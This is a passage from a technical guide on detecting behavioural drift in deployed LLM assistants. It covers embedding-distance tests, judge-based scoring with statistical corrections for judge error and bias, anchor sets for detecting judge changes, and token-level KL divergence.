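| 1 and 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −1, then 1 six times, then 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.625 |

In the last row, the new answers' distribution has a different shape from the baseline's, but the Fréchet distance is zero because the two distributions have the same mean and standard deviation.

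Some programs leave out pairs that match an answer with itself, which removes an upward bias in small samples. In the first row, the average distance within the baseline would then be 2 and the energy distance 0, so two answers are too few for this version. With 100 old answers, half at 0 and half at 2, and 100 new answers at 1, the energy distance would be 0.99.

### Stability Monitor

Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, built a monitoring service on the energy distance. Every few hours, Stability Monitor sends a fixed set of prompts to a model's public interface, several times each, and embeds the answers. One round takes 800 requests, each a few tokens long, and the resulting vectors are the endpoint's fingerprint. To compare two fingerprints, the program computes the energy distance for each prompt and adds up the distances.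 It then shuffles the answers to each prompt between the two fingerprints to get a p-value. It combines the p-values from successive rounds using a method designed for repeated checks. When there is enough evidence, it records a change and makes the latest fingerprint the new baseline.

To test it, Leshin and colleagues ran models on their own server, took a fingerprint every hour, and made five kinds of change without telling the monitor:

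| Change | Example | Fingerprints until detection |
|---|---|---|
| Model family | Qwen to Llama | 1 |
| Model version | Qwen2.5 0.5B to Qwen3 0.6B | 1 |
| Serving software | vLLM to Transformers | 1 |
| Precision of the weights | Qwen2.5 14B, 16-bit to 8-bit | 1 |
| Temperature | 0.7 to 0.6 | 18 |

Each change set off one alarm, with no others before the change or after the baseline was reset. The delay in detecting the temperature change is understandable. In the textbook example where the next word could be "all", "the", "your" or "that", lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 raises the probability of "all" only from 0.51 to 0.54. The answers become slightly less varied and their average barely moves. These results are encouraging, but Leshin and colleagues don't report detection rates over repeated trials or a false alarm rate over a long period without changes. Answers of a few tokens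 also can't show whether an assistant has started to ramble or contradict itself later in a reply.

They also monitored companies that host Kimi K2, a model whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot has published. In November 2025, Moonshot's own endpoint showed no changes, while nearly every fingerprint of DeepInfra's endpoint triggered an alarm. Over two days that month, each host's fingerprints were closer to one another than to any other host's, so a customer could have identified which of these hosts was answering. In December, the monitor detected a change at another host, Parasail, and the company confirmed that it had moved to different hardware after a machine failed.

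The DeepInfra result could mean that the company kept changing the model or that the endpoint's requests went to different kinds of machine. Leshin and colleagues note that these two cases are hard to distinguish.

### Testing distributions of similarity

Rauba and colleagues compare similarities between answers rather than the embedding vectors themselves. They draw the same number of answers from each system, then compute the cosine similarities between pairs of baseline answers and between baseline and new answers. If nothing has changed, the two sets of similarities should look alike. They measure the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric and bounded relative of the KL divergence. To get a p-value, they shuffle the answers rather than the similarities, because similarities that share an answer aren't independent.

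In their main experiment, they asked nine models a medical question with and without an instruction such as "Act as a doctor". They expected medical roles to change the answers little and roles such as a comedian or a child to change them a lot. For GPT-4, the four medical roles gave divergences of 0.20 to 0.25, none of them significant. The divergences were significant for the comedian (0.32) and for a reviewer for NeurIPS, a machine learning conference (0.28), but not for the child (0.27) or a robot from the future (0.15). The noise floor here therefore seems to be a divergence of about 0.2.

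Rauba and colleagues conclude that the smaller models are less robust, because their significant results did not follow the expected pattern, in which answers change for non-medical roles but not for medical ones. Gemma 2 9B did depart from this pattern, changing significantly for three medical roles and no non-medical ones. But Llama 3.1 8B fitted it better than GPT-4 did, changing significantly for three of the four non-medical roles and no medical ones.

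A non-significant result from this test is weak evidence that two models behave alike. When Rauba and colleagues used GPT-4 as the baseline, only two of the eight other models differed significantly from it, and GPT-2 was not one of them. They also varied the details of imaginary heart patients. Some changes, such as a new name, should not affect the advice, while others moved the patient into a different risk group and should affect it. With the threshold set so that 5% of the irrelevant changes counted as detected, they report detecting 2% to 23% of the relevant ones, depending on the model. The rate was 4% for GPT-3.5 and 6% for GPT-2. They treat this rate as a measure of how well each model responds to its input, but the low rates may just as well reflect a weakness of the measurement, since replies that recommend different treatment can use much the same words.

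### MAUVE and the clusters behind it

*MAUVE* (Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) popularized comparing distributions of embedded text. It measures how close a model's text is to human writing, which is the same problem as measuring drift with human text as the baseline.

MAUVE embeds 5,000 human texts and 5,000 model texts and groups the vectors into 500 clusters. The share of human texts in each cluster gives a distribution P, and the share of model texts gives Q. MAUVE compares each with a mixture, R = λP + (1 − λ)Q, to keep the KL divergence finite. The divergence of Q from R is large if the model writes things people don't, and the divergence of P from R is large if the model fails to write things people do. MAUVE rescales both divergences so that lower ones give higher scores, then varies λ from 0 to 1 to trace a curve of the trade-off between the two errors. The MAUVE score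 is the area under that curve. It is 1 if the distributions are the same and close to 0 if they have little in common.

For text from GPT-2, MAUVE was 0.02 when the model always chose the most probable word, which makes it repeat itself, and 0.88 with ordinary sampling. Across eight combinations of GPT-2 version and settings, MAUVE's rank correlation with people's judgments of how human the text seemed was 0.95. Pillutla and colleagues also found that GPT-2 wandered off the subject in longer texts. MAUVE fell as the texts got longer, but the texts appeared to improve when measured by the Fréchet distance.

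Pimentel, Meister and Cotterell (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation*, showed that MAUVE worked for a different reason from the one its inventors gave. The elaborate curve was unnecessary. Simpler divergences agreed with human judgments about as well or slightly better, provided that they used the clusters, and all of them did worse without. The clusters do not approximate the full distribution of texts, though. The KL divergence between two distributions of text splits exactly into two parts:

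divergence between texts = divergence between clusters + average divergence within clusters

MAUVE doesn't measure differences between answers in the same cluster. If "You can return the kettle" and "You can't return the kettle" fall into the same cluster, an assistant could switch from one to the other without changing the score.

To find out which features of text the clusters capture, Pimentel and colleagues compared 2,500 human-written web texts with 2,500 others that they had altered. Deleting every "a", "an" and "the" had almost no effect, and the altered texts still scored closer to human writing than GPT-2's text did. Cutting the texts to a third of their length had a larger effect. Shuffling the words, or deleting all common words such as "that" and "so", made the texts score as completely different from the unaltered ones. The clusters also reflected whether a review was positive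 or negative, but they reflected its topic or author only if they had been built from texts that differed mainly in that respect.

Companies that monitor models use a simpler version of the same idea. In *Measuring Distributional Shifts in Text*, Gupta, Rastegarpanah and colleagues (2023) describe a system from the monitoring company Fiddler AI that builds clusters from the baseline alone and tracks what share of later texts falls into each. About ten clusters were enough in their tests. But they created most of the drift by changing the mix of subjects, such as by adding more science posts, and subject matter is what embeddings represent best.

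### Length and topic

A difference in length can cause a large embedding distance. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (Liu and Shu, 2026) re-examined an earlier study by Liu, which had found that conservatives on a Reddit forum began to write more alike after late 2022. Liu and Shu cut 20,000 long comments to their first 10 words and measured the average cosine similarity between the shortened comments, then repeated this with longer cuts of up to 150 words.

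| Embedding model | Similarity at 10 words | Similarity at 150 words |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 (used in the earlier study) | 0.904 | 0.968 |
| BGE | 0.452 | 0.612 |
| mpnet | between 0.125 and 0.151 at every length | no steady trend |

The rise for DeBERTa is eight times the effect that the earlier study reported. Liu and Shu then replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length, regardless of who wrote it or when. This placebo reproduced 81% of the supposed difference between conservatives and liberals. On two technical question-and-answer sites, answers appeared to become more alike after ChatGPT's release, but they had only become longer, and the placebo reproduced the entire apparent increase in similarity.

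It is less clear why length matters. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) argues that the cause is the variety of content in long texts, not length itself. Many embedding models average the vectors of all the tokens in a text, and a long text usually covers several things, so its average lies nearer the middle. The paper separates variety from length by comparing texts that repeat one sentence with texts that join different sentences. Liu and Shu's cuts can't separate the two, because the first 150 words of a comment contain more ideas than the first 10. Not every embedding model has the problem. *An Automated Length-Aware Quality Metric for Summarization* (2025) found no dimension of its model's vectors that was strongly correlated with length.

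For the shop, a change in length is a real change in behavior, unlike in the Reddit study, where it was a distraction. But if the new assistant gives the same information in half as many words, the embedding distance may be large, and the operator may misread that as a change in meaning.

Shared topics have a similar effect. Liu and Shu found that comments in separate discussions became more alike in weeks with major political news, and that the effect disappeared once they removed the week's main topic from the vectors. A shop's logs would also become more alike in a week when every customer asked about a recalled kettle. Sending both assistants the same fixed probe set avoids this.

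### Negations, numbers and facts

Conversely, an important change can produce a small distance. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, gives the example of the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity". One embedding model, BGE-base, gave it a similarity of 0.88 to a close paraphrase and 0.96 to its own negation. Cao then tested eight general-purpose embedding models on pairs of sentences that people had rated for similarity. The models put a sentence closer to its negation than to the other sentence in the pair in about 23% of the pairs rated nearly equivalent and in 52% of those rated roughly similar.

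Embeddings also capture numbers poorly. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) tested whether 13 embedding models could match texts by their numerical details, and their average accuracy was 54%, where guessing would give 50%. In *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026), similarity followed the spelling of numbers more closely than their value for 19 of 24 models. An answer's embedding may therefore hardly change if its stated return period goes from 30 days to 60.

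Embedding distances also do a poor job of separating plausible factual errors from correct answers. Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, measured how far each answer was from the documents it was supposed to be based on, and set a threshold that would catch 95% of the unfaithful answers. This worked perfectly when the wrong answers came from other questions, but when they were plausible errors written by ChatGPT, the threshold also flagged every faithful answer. GPT-4o mini, instructed to judge the same kind of answers, flagged only 7% of the faithful ones but caught only 67% of the errors. With a threshold set to catch the same share of errors, embeddings would still have flagged about 78% of the faithful answers. Marín (2026), in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, argues from the way embedding models are trained that the angles between vectors can't separate a factual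 error from a correct answer that shares its vocabulary and framing.

However, *Hallucination Detection* (Ricco, Cima and Di Pietro, 2025) found statistically significant differences between the distances for made-up and correct answers, and used them to classify answers with 66% accuracy. The two sets of results are compatible, because a difference too small to identify one wrong answer can still show up in the average of many. Suppose the switch from 30 to 60 days moves every answer by 0.05 in the same direction, and ordinary rewording scatters the answers along that direction with a standard deviation of 0.3. No single answer would look unusual, but a test with about 565 answers from each assistant would detect the shift 80% of the time at the 0.05 significance level.

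Such a test may therefore give a significant result when the distance is tiny, and a tiny distance doesn't mean the change is unimportant. If only one answer in a hundred has the wrong return period, even the test will probably not detect it.

### A different embedding model is a different ruler

Rauba and colleagues repeated their role experiment with four embedding models. The table gives the divergences for some of the roles, and an asterisk marks results significant at the 0.05 level.

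| "Act as a …" | Ada | Jasper | Stella | Kalm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | 0.21 | 0.07* | 0.07* | 0.03* |
| medical supervisor | 0.17 | 0.09* | 0.08* | 0.05* |
| robot from the future | 0.26* | 0.04* | 0.04* | 0.05* |
| comedian | 0.24 | 0.36* | 0.31* | 0.23* |
| child | 0.33* | 0.48* | 0.41* | 0.35* |

The child role made the largest difference with all four embedding models. The models gave different results on whether "Act as a doctor" changes anything, which was the question the experiment was meant to answer. The robot role's distance was well above those of the medical roles with Ada, but no higher than the supervisor's with the other three models. Using the energy distance instead of the Jensen–Shannon divergence also changed the results, making all eight roles significant, including the four medical ones.

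Li and colleagues had more reassuring results when they used three embedding models to measure how much language models' answers changed after a question was reworded. The scores differed between embedding models, but the ranking of the language models stayed the same. However, the three embedding models were closely related, and the largest gap was between GPT-3.5 and much weaker models such as GPT-2, so an operator comparing two consecutive versions of one assistant can't count on the same agreement. Gupta and colleagues found that no embedding model was consistently the most sensitive to drift.

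Raw similarity scores can't be compared across embedding models. Liu and Shu found that the average cosine similarity between two random Reddit comments was 0.92 with DeBERTa and 0.11 with mpnet. A similarity of 0.9 would therefore be very high with mpnet but ordinary with DeBERTa.

### What can be done about it

The operator should use the same version of one embedding model throughout, and save the answers as text as well as vectors. If the provider withdraws the model, the operator can then embed both sets of answers again with a new one. Dividing each distance by the noise floor makes the results easier to compare, and checking them with a second, unrelated embedding model shows whether they depend on the choice of model.

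To correct for length, Liu and Shu recommend sorting texts into bands of similar length, measuring within each band and averaging the results. In their data, this removed the false effect with all three embedding models. An operator who does this should report the change in length separately, since the correction hides it. Liu and Shu warn against another common remedy, subtracting the average of all vectors and rescaling what is left to length 1. They tested it on stories from a well-known experiment, in which writers who got an idea from AI had produced more similar stories. After the adjustment, those writers' stories seemed more varied instead.

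Some researchers have tried to make embeddings more sensitive to negation. Cao gives more weight to the dimensions that respond to it. On a difficult three-option test, this raised average accuracy from 59% to 74% with only 200 training examples, so the original embeddings already contained some of the information. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) instead trains the embedding model further on examples written by a language model. Neither method would help detect a wrong return period.

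The operator can also measure the blind spots directly, much as Pimentel and colleagues did when they deleted the articles. The operator takes half of the baseline answers, changes "30 days" to "60 days" or "can" to "can't" wherever it appears, and measures the distance to the other half. If that distance is no larger than the noise floor, the embedding distance can't detect that error. A short program that finds the return period in each answer and counts how often it is wrong would work better.

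## Can classifiers and LLM judges measure a change without changing themselves?

A short program that looks for a wrong return period measures one specific behavior, so it avoids the blind spots of comparing whole texts. But most behaviors a shop cares about, such as rudeness, can't be detected by finding a number in the answer. The operator needs a trained classifier or another language model to recognize them, and both make mistakes. Their provider may also update them without notice, so a rise in measured rudeness can come from a change in either the assistant or the scorer.

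### How a behavior becomes a number

Several kinds of program can produce behavior scores like those Richter and colleagues compare. Suppose a customer asks about returning a kettle, and the new assistant replies, "30 days. It's on the receipt, if you'd bothered to look." The table shows how four kinds of program might score this reply.

| Method | How it works | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Looks for words on a list of insults | 0, since there are none |
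| Trained classifier | Estimates, from thousands of labeled examples, how likely people are to call the reply rude | 0.35 |
| Judge with a rubric | Reads a description of each grade and picks one | 4 out of 5 for rudeness |
| Pairwise judge | Reads the reply next to the baseline's and picks the politer one | The baseline's |

A rule is cheap and never changes, but it misses every kind of rudeness that its writer didn't think of. A classifier generalizes better, and an operator who runs it on their own computers can keep the same version for years, but it only covers behaviors that someone has trained it to recognize. A judge with a rubric can score anything the operator can describe in a paragraph. (Finding changes that nobody has thought to describe takes other methods.)

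A pairwise judge compares two answers directly, so it can detect differences too small to change a grade on a five-point scale. It produces a win rate, the share of comparisons in which it prefers the new assistant, which should be about 50% if nothing has changed. The win rate doesn't measure how rude either assistant is, so both may still be insulting customers even if the judge rates the new one politer 70% of the time.

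### When the average hides a change

The simplest way to use behavior scores is to compare their averages, but this can miss a change. Suppose the old assistant's replies all get a toxicity score of 0.05, while 95% of the new assistant's replies get 0 and the other 5% are abusive and get 1. The average is 0.05 for both assistants.

Comparing the full distributions of scores reveals the change. The Wasserstein distance, for example, is the average amount scores have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Here 95% of the scores move by 0.05 and 5% move by 0.95, so the distance is 0.095. Richter and colleagues also use a distance computed by training a small neural network to transform the scores so that the averages of the two distributions differ as much as possible.

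The average is often good enough. When Richter and colleagues compared seven variants of Llama 3 8B with the original, including one without safety training, the average toxicity and both distances moved together. An operator who plots the two histograms can quickly see whether they differ in a way the average doesn't show.

### How a judge's errors distort the rate

Many judges only answer yes or no, for example to the question "Is this reply rude?" Sensitivity is the share of rude replies that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of acceptable replies that it correctly leaves alone. Call these s and c, and let r be the true share of rude replies. The judge flags a rude reply with probability s and an acceptable one with probability 1 − c, so the observed rate o is

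o = s × r + (1 − c) × (1 − r)

Suppose a judge has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and 1% of 10,000 replies are rude. The judge flags 90 of the 100 rude replies and 495 of the 9,900 acceptable ones. It flags 585 replies in total, or 5.85%, and most of them are false alarms.

| | True rate | Specificity | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1% | 95% | 5.85% |
| The assistant becomes ruder | 3% | 95% | 7.55% |
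| The judge becomes stricter | 1% | 92% | 8.82% |

If rudeness triples, the observed rate rises by 1.70 percentage points. If a judge update lowers specificity by three points, the observed rate rises by 2.97 points, even though the assistant hasn't changed. Specificity has this large an effect because nearly all the replies are acceptable, so a small increase in the false positive rate produces many more flags.

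A measured rate near zero can also be misleading. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge in commercial use that caught only about 20% of the kinds of failure that people found. If such a judge raises no false alarms, the true rate is about five times the observed one. If it flags nothing, multiplying by five still gives zero, and only human labels can show how much it is missing.

### Correcting the rate with human labels

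If people label a sample of replies and the judge scores the same ones, the operator can estimate s and c and solve the equation for the true rate:

r = (o + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. For the ruder assistant, it gives (0.0755 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.85 = 3%, which is the true rate. But the correction needs current error rates. If the judge's specificity has fallen to 92% and the operator still uses 95%, the correction turns the unchanged assistant's 8.82% into 4.5%, although the true rate is 1%.

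The estimates of s and c are uncertain too. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the corrected rate as approximately

[ o(1 − o)/n + (1 − r)² c(1 − c)/m₀ + r² s(1 − s)/m₁ ] / (s + c − 1)²

Here n is the number of replies that only the judge has scored, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of acceptable and rude replies that people have labeled. With 10,000 judged replies and 100 labels of each kind, the corrected rate of 3% has a standard error of 2.5 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from zero to about 8%. Almost all of that uncertainty comes from estimating the specificity, so most of the labels should go to acceptable replies. Under the rule Lee and colleagues derive for dividing the labels, people would label about nine acceptable replies for each rude one here.

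In simulations with 1,000 judged answers and 200 labels, their corrected intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time, while the uncorrected intervals almost never did. They also tested the method on human votes between pairs of chatbots, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge. The intervals for six models' win rates contained the true value in 95% to 99% of trials, but were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

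An operator who has 200 human labels might do better without the judge. Labeling 200 randomly chosen replies would give an estimate of the 3% rate with a standard error of only 1.2 points. Lee and colleagues found that the corrected judge gives a more precise estimate than the same number of human labels only if the judge is accurate and the true rate isn't too close to 0 or 1. None of the seven judges they tested on the chatbot votes was accurate enough, though GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

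The judge is much more useful for measuring a change. If its error rates are the same for both assistants, subtracting one observed rate from the other gives

observed change = (s + c − 1) × true change

The false alarms largely cancel, and the judge measures a change of 1.7 points when the true change is 2. With 10,000 judged replies from each assistant and the same 200 labels, the standard error of the corrected change is about 0.4 points. The labels alone, 100 for each assistant, would give a standard error of 2 points.

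The result then depends on whether the judge makes the same errors on both systems. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case where it did not. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's, and its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates increased Gemma's apparent deficit to 33 points, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. Two versions of one assistant are probably more alike than these two models, but an update that changes the assistant's style can change the judge's errors too.

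The safer method is to label some replies from each system. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) starts from the human average and adjusts it using the judge:

estimate = human average + weight × (judge's average on all replies − judge's average on the labeled ones)

Suppose people call 3% of 500 randomly chosen replies rude, and the judge flags 8% of those 500 but 7.55% of 10,000 other replies. The labeled sample probably contains slightly too many rude replies, so the estimate should be a little below 3%. PPI++, the refined version that Fiedler tested, multiplies the 0.45-point difference by a weight chosen to minimize the variance, then subtracts the result from 3%. Here the best weight is about a third, so the estimate is 2.85%. Its variance is a little under 30% lower than with the human labels alone. If the judge is useless, the weight falls to zero and the estimate is the human average.

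According to Fiedler, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found PPI++ more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction for yes-or-no judgments. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen because PPI is biased when the labels come from a period with a different true rate, but they assume that the judge's error rates stay the same. An operator who must reuse the old assistant's labels has to make that assumption too, while one who can label new replies doesn't and should use PPI++. PPI++ can still be inaccurate. In Fiedler's biology example, it correctly put Gemma ahead, but its estimate of 14.9 points was three times too large.

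Resampling can also estimate the uncertainty, without a variance formula. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to classify 65,704 pairs of items from different reviewers of scientific papers as similar or not. On 164 pairs with known labels, GPT-5.4 had a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. The study then repeated the correction for these errors 10,000 times, each time drawing a new sample of papers and new values of sensitivity and specificity, and took the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval.

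### Which biases cancel in a comparison?

Judges also have systematic biases unrelated to the behavior being measured. Some of these affect the old and new assistants equally and so cancel out, but only under conditions that the operator can check.

Position bias is a preference for the answer in a particular place, such as the one shown first. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, showed 21 judges every pair of answers in both orders and measured how far the first answer's win rate was from 50%. The difference was 0.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for the small model Qwen 3 8B. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, reversed the order of answers in pairs designed to mislead judges, and MiniMax-M2.7 changed 14.7% of its verdicts.

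If the operator always shows the baseline's answer first, a judge with a 10-point bias toward the first answer will give an unchanged assistant a win rate of 40%. Putting the baseline first in a random half of the comparisons removes the bias on average. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) describes a stricter procedure, in which the operator shows the judge each pair in both orders and records a tie if the two verdicts conflict. This doubles the number of judge calls. A judge that grades one answer at a time does not have this order bias.

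How much judges prefer long answers is less clear. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between the difference in length and the verdict for any of their 21 judges. Soumik instead wrote 50 pairs of answers with the same content, one nearly three times as long as the other, and measured how much more often each judge chose the longer one, on a scale from −1 (never chose it) to 1 (always chose it).

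| Judge | Preference for the longer answer | Preference for formatted text |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

The study by Norman and colleagues included all five judges or close equivalents, so differences in method probably explain most of the disagreement. Ordinary answers differ in quality as well as length, which can hide a preference that appears when the content is the same. With only 50 pairs, though, the two negative values could easily be due to chance.

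The last column shows how much the judges preferred text with headings, bullet points and bold type to plain text with the same content. Two people compared 30 of these pairs and chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it at least 73% of the time.

These preferences cancel if the old and new assistants write answers of similar length and format. Suppose a judge adds 0.1 to the score of any reply with bullet points. If both assistants use them in 10% of replies, the difference between their average scores is unaffected. If the new assistant uses them in 60%, its average rises by an extra 0.05, which the operator may mistake for better service. Removing the formatting before judging prevents this particular error, and grading answers of similar length separately helps with the other one. (A company can also train a model to exploit a judge's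 preferences, which is a different problem.)

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favor its own answers. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that it persists even when the judge follows a detailed rubric, and that it is strongest for answers the judge recognizes as its own. The bias largely cancels if neither assistant is related to the judge, but not if the shop switches to a model from the company that makes the judge. The operator should hide the models' names, because *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that labels naming an answer's author can bias a judge for or against the answer.

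Asking the same judge repeatedly doesn't remove its biases. Yang and colleagues had Qwen3 1.7B vote on difficult pairs, and its accuracy was 46.3% with one vote and 48.2% with five, because it usually repeated its mistakes. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) proposes a single statistical model that estimates position, length and self-preference bias together with each judge's severity. This can correct only the biases the statistical model includes, so a preference for bullet points would remain unless someone added a term for it.

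### What happens when the judge changes

The clearest way to see a judge change is to have two versions score the same texts. *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem*, an ICLR 2026 workshop paper, did this with saved outputs. ChatGPT graded eight answers from Gemini under three versions of the judging procedure. Under version 0, all eight failed the formatting requirements and averaged 0 out of 10. Under versions 1 and 2, none failed, and the averages were 8 and 10. Eight answers are very few, but since the answers stayed the same, every change in their scores must come from the judge.

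The same paper also tested different prompts for the models that wrote the answers. When the prompts only implied the required format instead of stating it, answers that broke the format rose from 8 of 48 to 34 of 48, and the average score fell from 7.69 to 2.75. On a dashboard, this real change in behavior would look much like the effect of changing the judge. The paper recommends that operators keep the same version of both the judge's prompt and the answering models' prompt, and never combine scores from different judge versions.

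Changing the model while keeping the same judging prompt can have a similar effect. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models grade 977 Brazilian school essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. All five version changes in the study shifted the average score. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the essays 133 points lower on average than Sonnet 4.5, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite scored them 125 points higher than Nova Lite. Checking each judge's correlation with human grades would not have revealed how severe the judge was, because the correlations were all between 0.47 and 0.56 even though the most lenient and most severe judges were 219 points apart.

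Newer judges aren't always stricter, and the average may not describe the change well. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three models grade the same machine learning research proposals. They distinguish three kinds of change, each needing a different response.

| What changes | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Scores shift, but the order mostly holds | Qwen 3.6 was about 0.3 standard deviations more lenient than Qwen 3.5 | Adjust the new scores |
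| The order of the texts changes | Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones | Grade the old texts again |
| The scores stop distinguishing texts | Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of proposals the same score | Don't use the new judge |

The Mistral judge still wrote a specific explanation for each proposal, so someone who read only a few might not have noticed the problem. Gemma 4, by contrast, separated sound proposals from flawed ones much better than Gemma 3 did. A better judge, like a worse one, can therefore make old and new scores impossible to compare. Zhang and Yang suggest running about 200 test gradings to find out which kind of change has happened. They chose the procedure's thresholds after seeing much of their data, but it also gave sensible diagnoses for two later pairs of models.

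### Frozen judges, re-scored baselines and anchor sets

The obvious remedy is to keep the judge's model, prompt and settings the same. This is easiest with a model whose weights the operator can store, though the operator then has to pay for the hardware and maintain the old serving software. If a provider hosts the judge, it may withdraw access. In Sunkavalli's study, Claude Sonnet 4 graded the Portuguese essays, but the provider restricted access to the model before it could grade the English ones.

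*PromptOps* (2026) points out that even a frozen judge may come to agree less with people because the conversations it grades have changed. For example, a judge tested on plain replies may not recognize sarcasm when a new assistant starts using it. Keeping an old judge also means giving up the better accuracy of newer ones.

As with a change of embedding model, an operator who has to change judges can run the new one on both sets of saved answers. Suppose the new judge's specificity is 92% and the assistant's true rate of rudeness has risen from 1% to 3%. The new judge flags 8.82% of the baseline answers and 10.46% of the current ones, a difference of 1.64 points, close to the 1.70 that the old judge would have found. Comparing the new judge's 10.46% with the old judge's baseline of 5.85% would give a difference of 4.61 points. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) reports a price of $0.00156 per grading,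 at which regrading 10,000 saved answers would cost about $16.

This works when the operator knows the judge has changed. To detect unannounced changes, the operator can keep an anchor set, a fixed collection of answers with human labels, and have the current judge grade it regularly. The answers and labels never change, so a lasting shift in the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels must come from the judge.

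Li tested this by replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, which raised most average scores by 0.02 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 anchors and one graded after every five ordinary answers, the method detected the change in all 60 runs on one dataset and in 50 of 60 on another. With 50 anchors and one graded after every 20 answers, it detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset. Sunkavalli found that 20 anchor essays were enough to detect four of the five version changes with at least 86% power, but the smallest change, a shift of 19 points, needed about 100.

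A stricter judge may also set off an alarm about the assistant before the anchors show that the judge has changed. Li therefore waits for up to 300 more answers before blaming the assistant. When Li told the judge to choose the lower grade in doubtful cases, this method correctly reported a judge change in 110 of 120 runs on the first dataset and made no such errors on the second. In half of these runs the assistant had also become worse, but the method still reported only the judge change, so the operator should fix the judge and then measure the assistant again.

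Anchors can also help convert scores from one judge version to another. In Sunkavalli's study, a group of essays scored 133 points lower when graded by Sonnet 4.6 than by Sonnet 4.5. Adjusting each version's scores with 100 human-graded essays reduced this false decline to 0.1 points on average, with a typical error of about 7 points for any one set of anchors. The two versions will still disagree about individual essays, because the adjustment corrects only the average. Anchors drawn from old answers may also give the wrong adjustment for new ones. Gemma 4 was 0.30 standard deviations stricter than Gemma 3 on Zhang and Yang's anchors, but only 0.11 stricter on their larger collection of proposals. The operator should therefore add some newly labeled answers from the current assistant to the anchors, and have both judges grade them before the old judge becomes unavailable.

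## What do token probabilities and one-token probes reveal?

Embeddings, classifiers and judges all work on the finished text, and each adds its own errors. The probabilities the model gave to each token before sampling need no scorer, and they reveal much smaller changes. Suppose an update raises the probability of "all" after "So long and thanks for" from 0.44 to 0.45. An operator who can only count how often "all" appears would need about 39,000 answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting this change at the 0.05 level. With the probabilities, a few requests are enough, provided the reported value varies little between requests.

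### KL divergence, token by token

The usual distance built from these probabilities is the KL divergence. For a prompt x, a baseline P and a current system Q, it is

KL(P‖Q) = sum over all answers y of P(y|x) × log( P(y|x) / Q(y|x) )

Divergence is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. A divergence of 1 nat means that the baseline's answers are about 2.7 times as likely under the baseline as under the current system, using a geometric average.

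The direction matters because the formula averages over the baseline's answers. Suppose the old assistant offered a voucher in 10% of its replies and the new one does so in 0.1%. The divergence from old to new is 0.37 nats, but from new to old it is 0.10. If the rates were reversed, the two divergences would swap. An operator should therefore average over the new assistant's answers to detect new behaviors, and over the old assistant's answers to detect lost ones.

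The probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, so the logarithm of the ratio is a sum with one term per token. The divergence between whole answers splits up in the same way:

KL(P‖Q) = sum over positions n of the average KL between the two next-token distributions at n

The average is over the text that the baseline might have written before position n. These small terms add up, so an average divergence of 0.01 nats per token gives a divergence of 5 nats over a 500-token answer.

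Suppose the model chooses between two near-synonyms at every token. The old assistant picks each half the time, and the new one picks them 57% and 43% of the time, a divergence of 0.01 nats per token. Customers are unlikely to notice the difference. But over 500 such choices, a typical answer from the old assistant is about 150 times more likely under the old assistant than under the new one. Someone comparing both probabilities for an answer would correctly guess which assistant wrote it about 94% of the time.

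A KL figure means little unless readers know whether it is per token or per answer. If the new assistant writes answers twice as long, the KL per answer will roughly double even if the KL per token stays the same.

### Estimating it from samples

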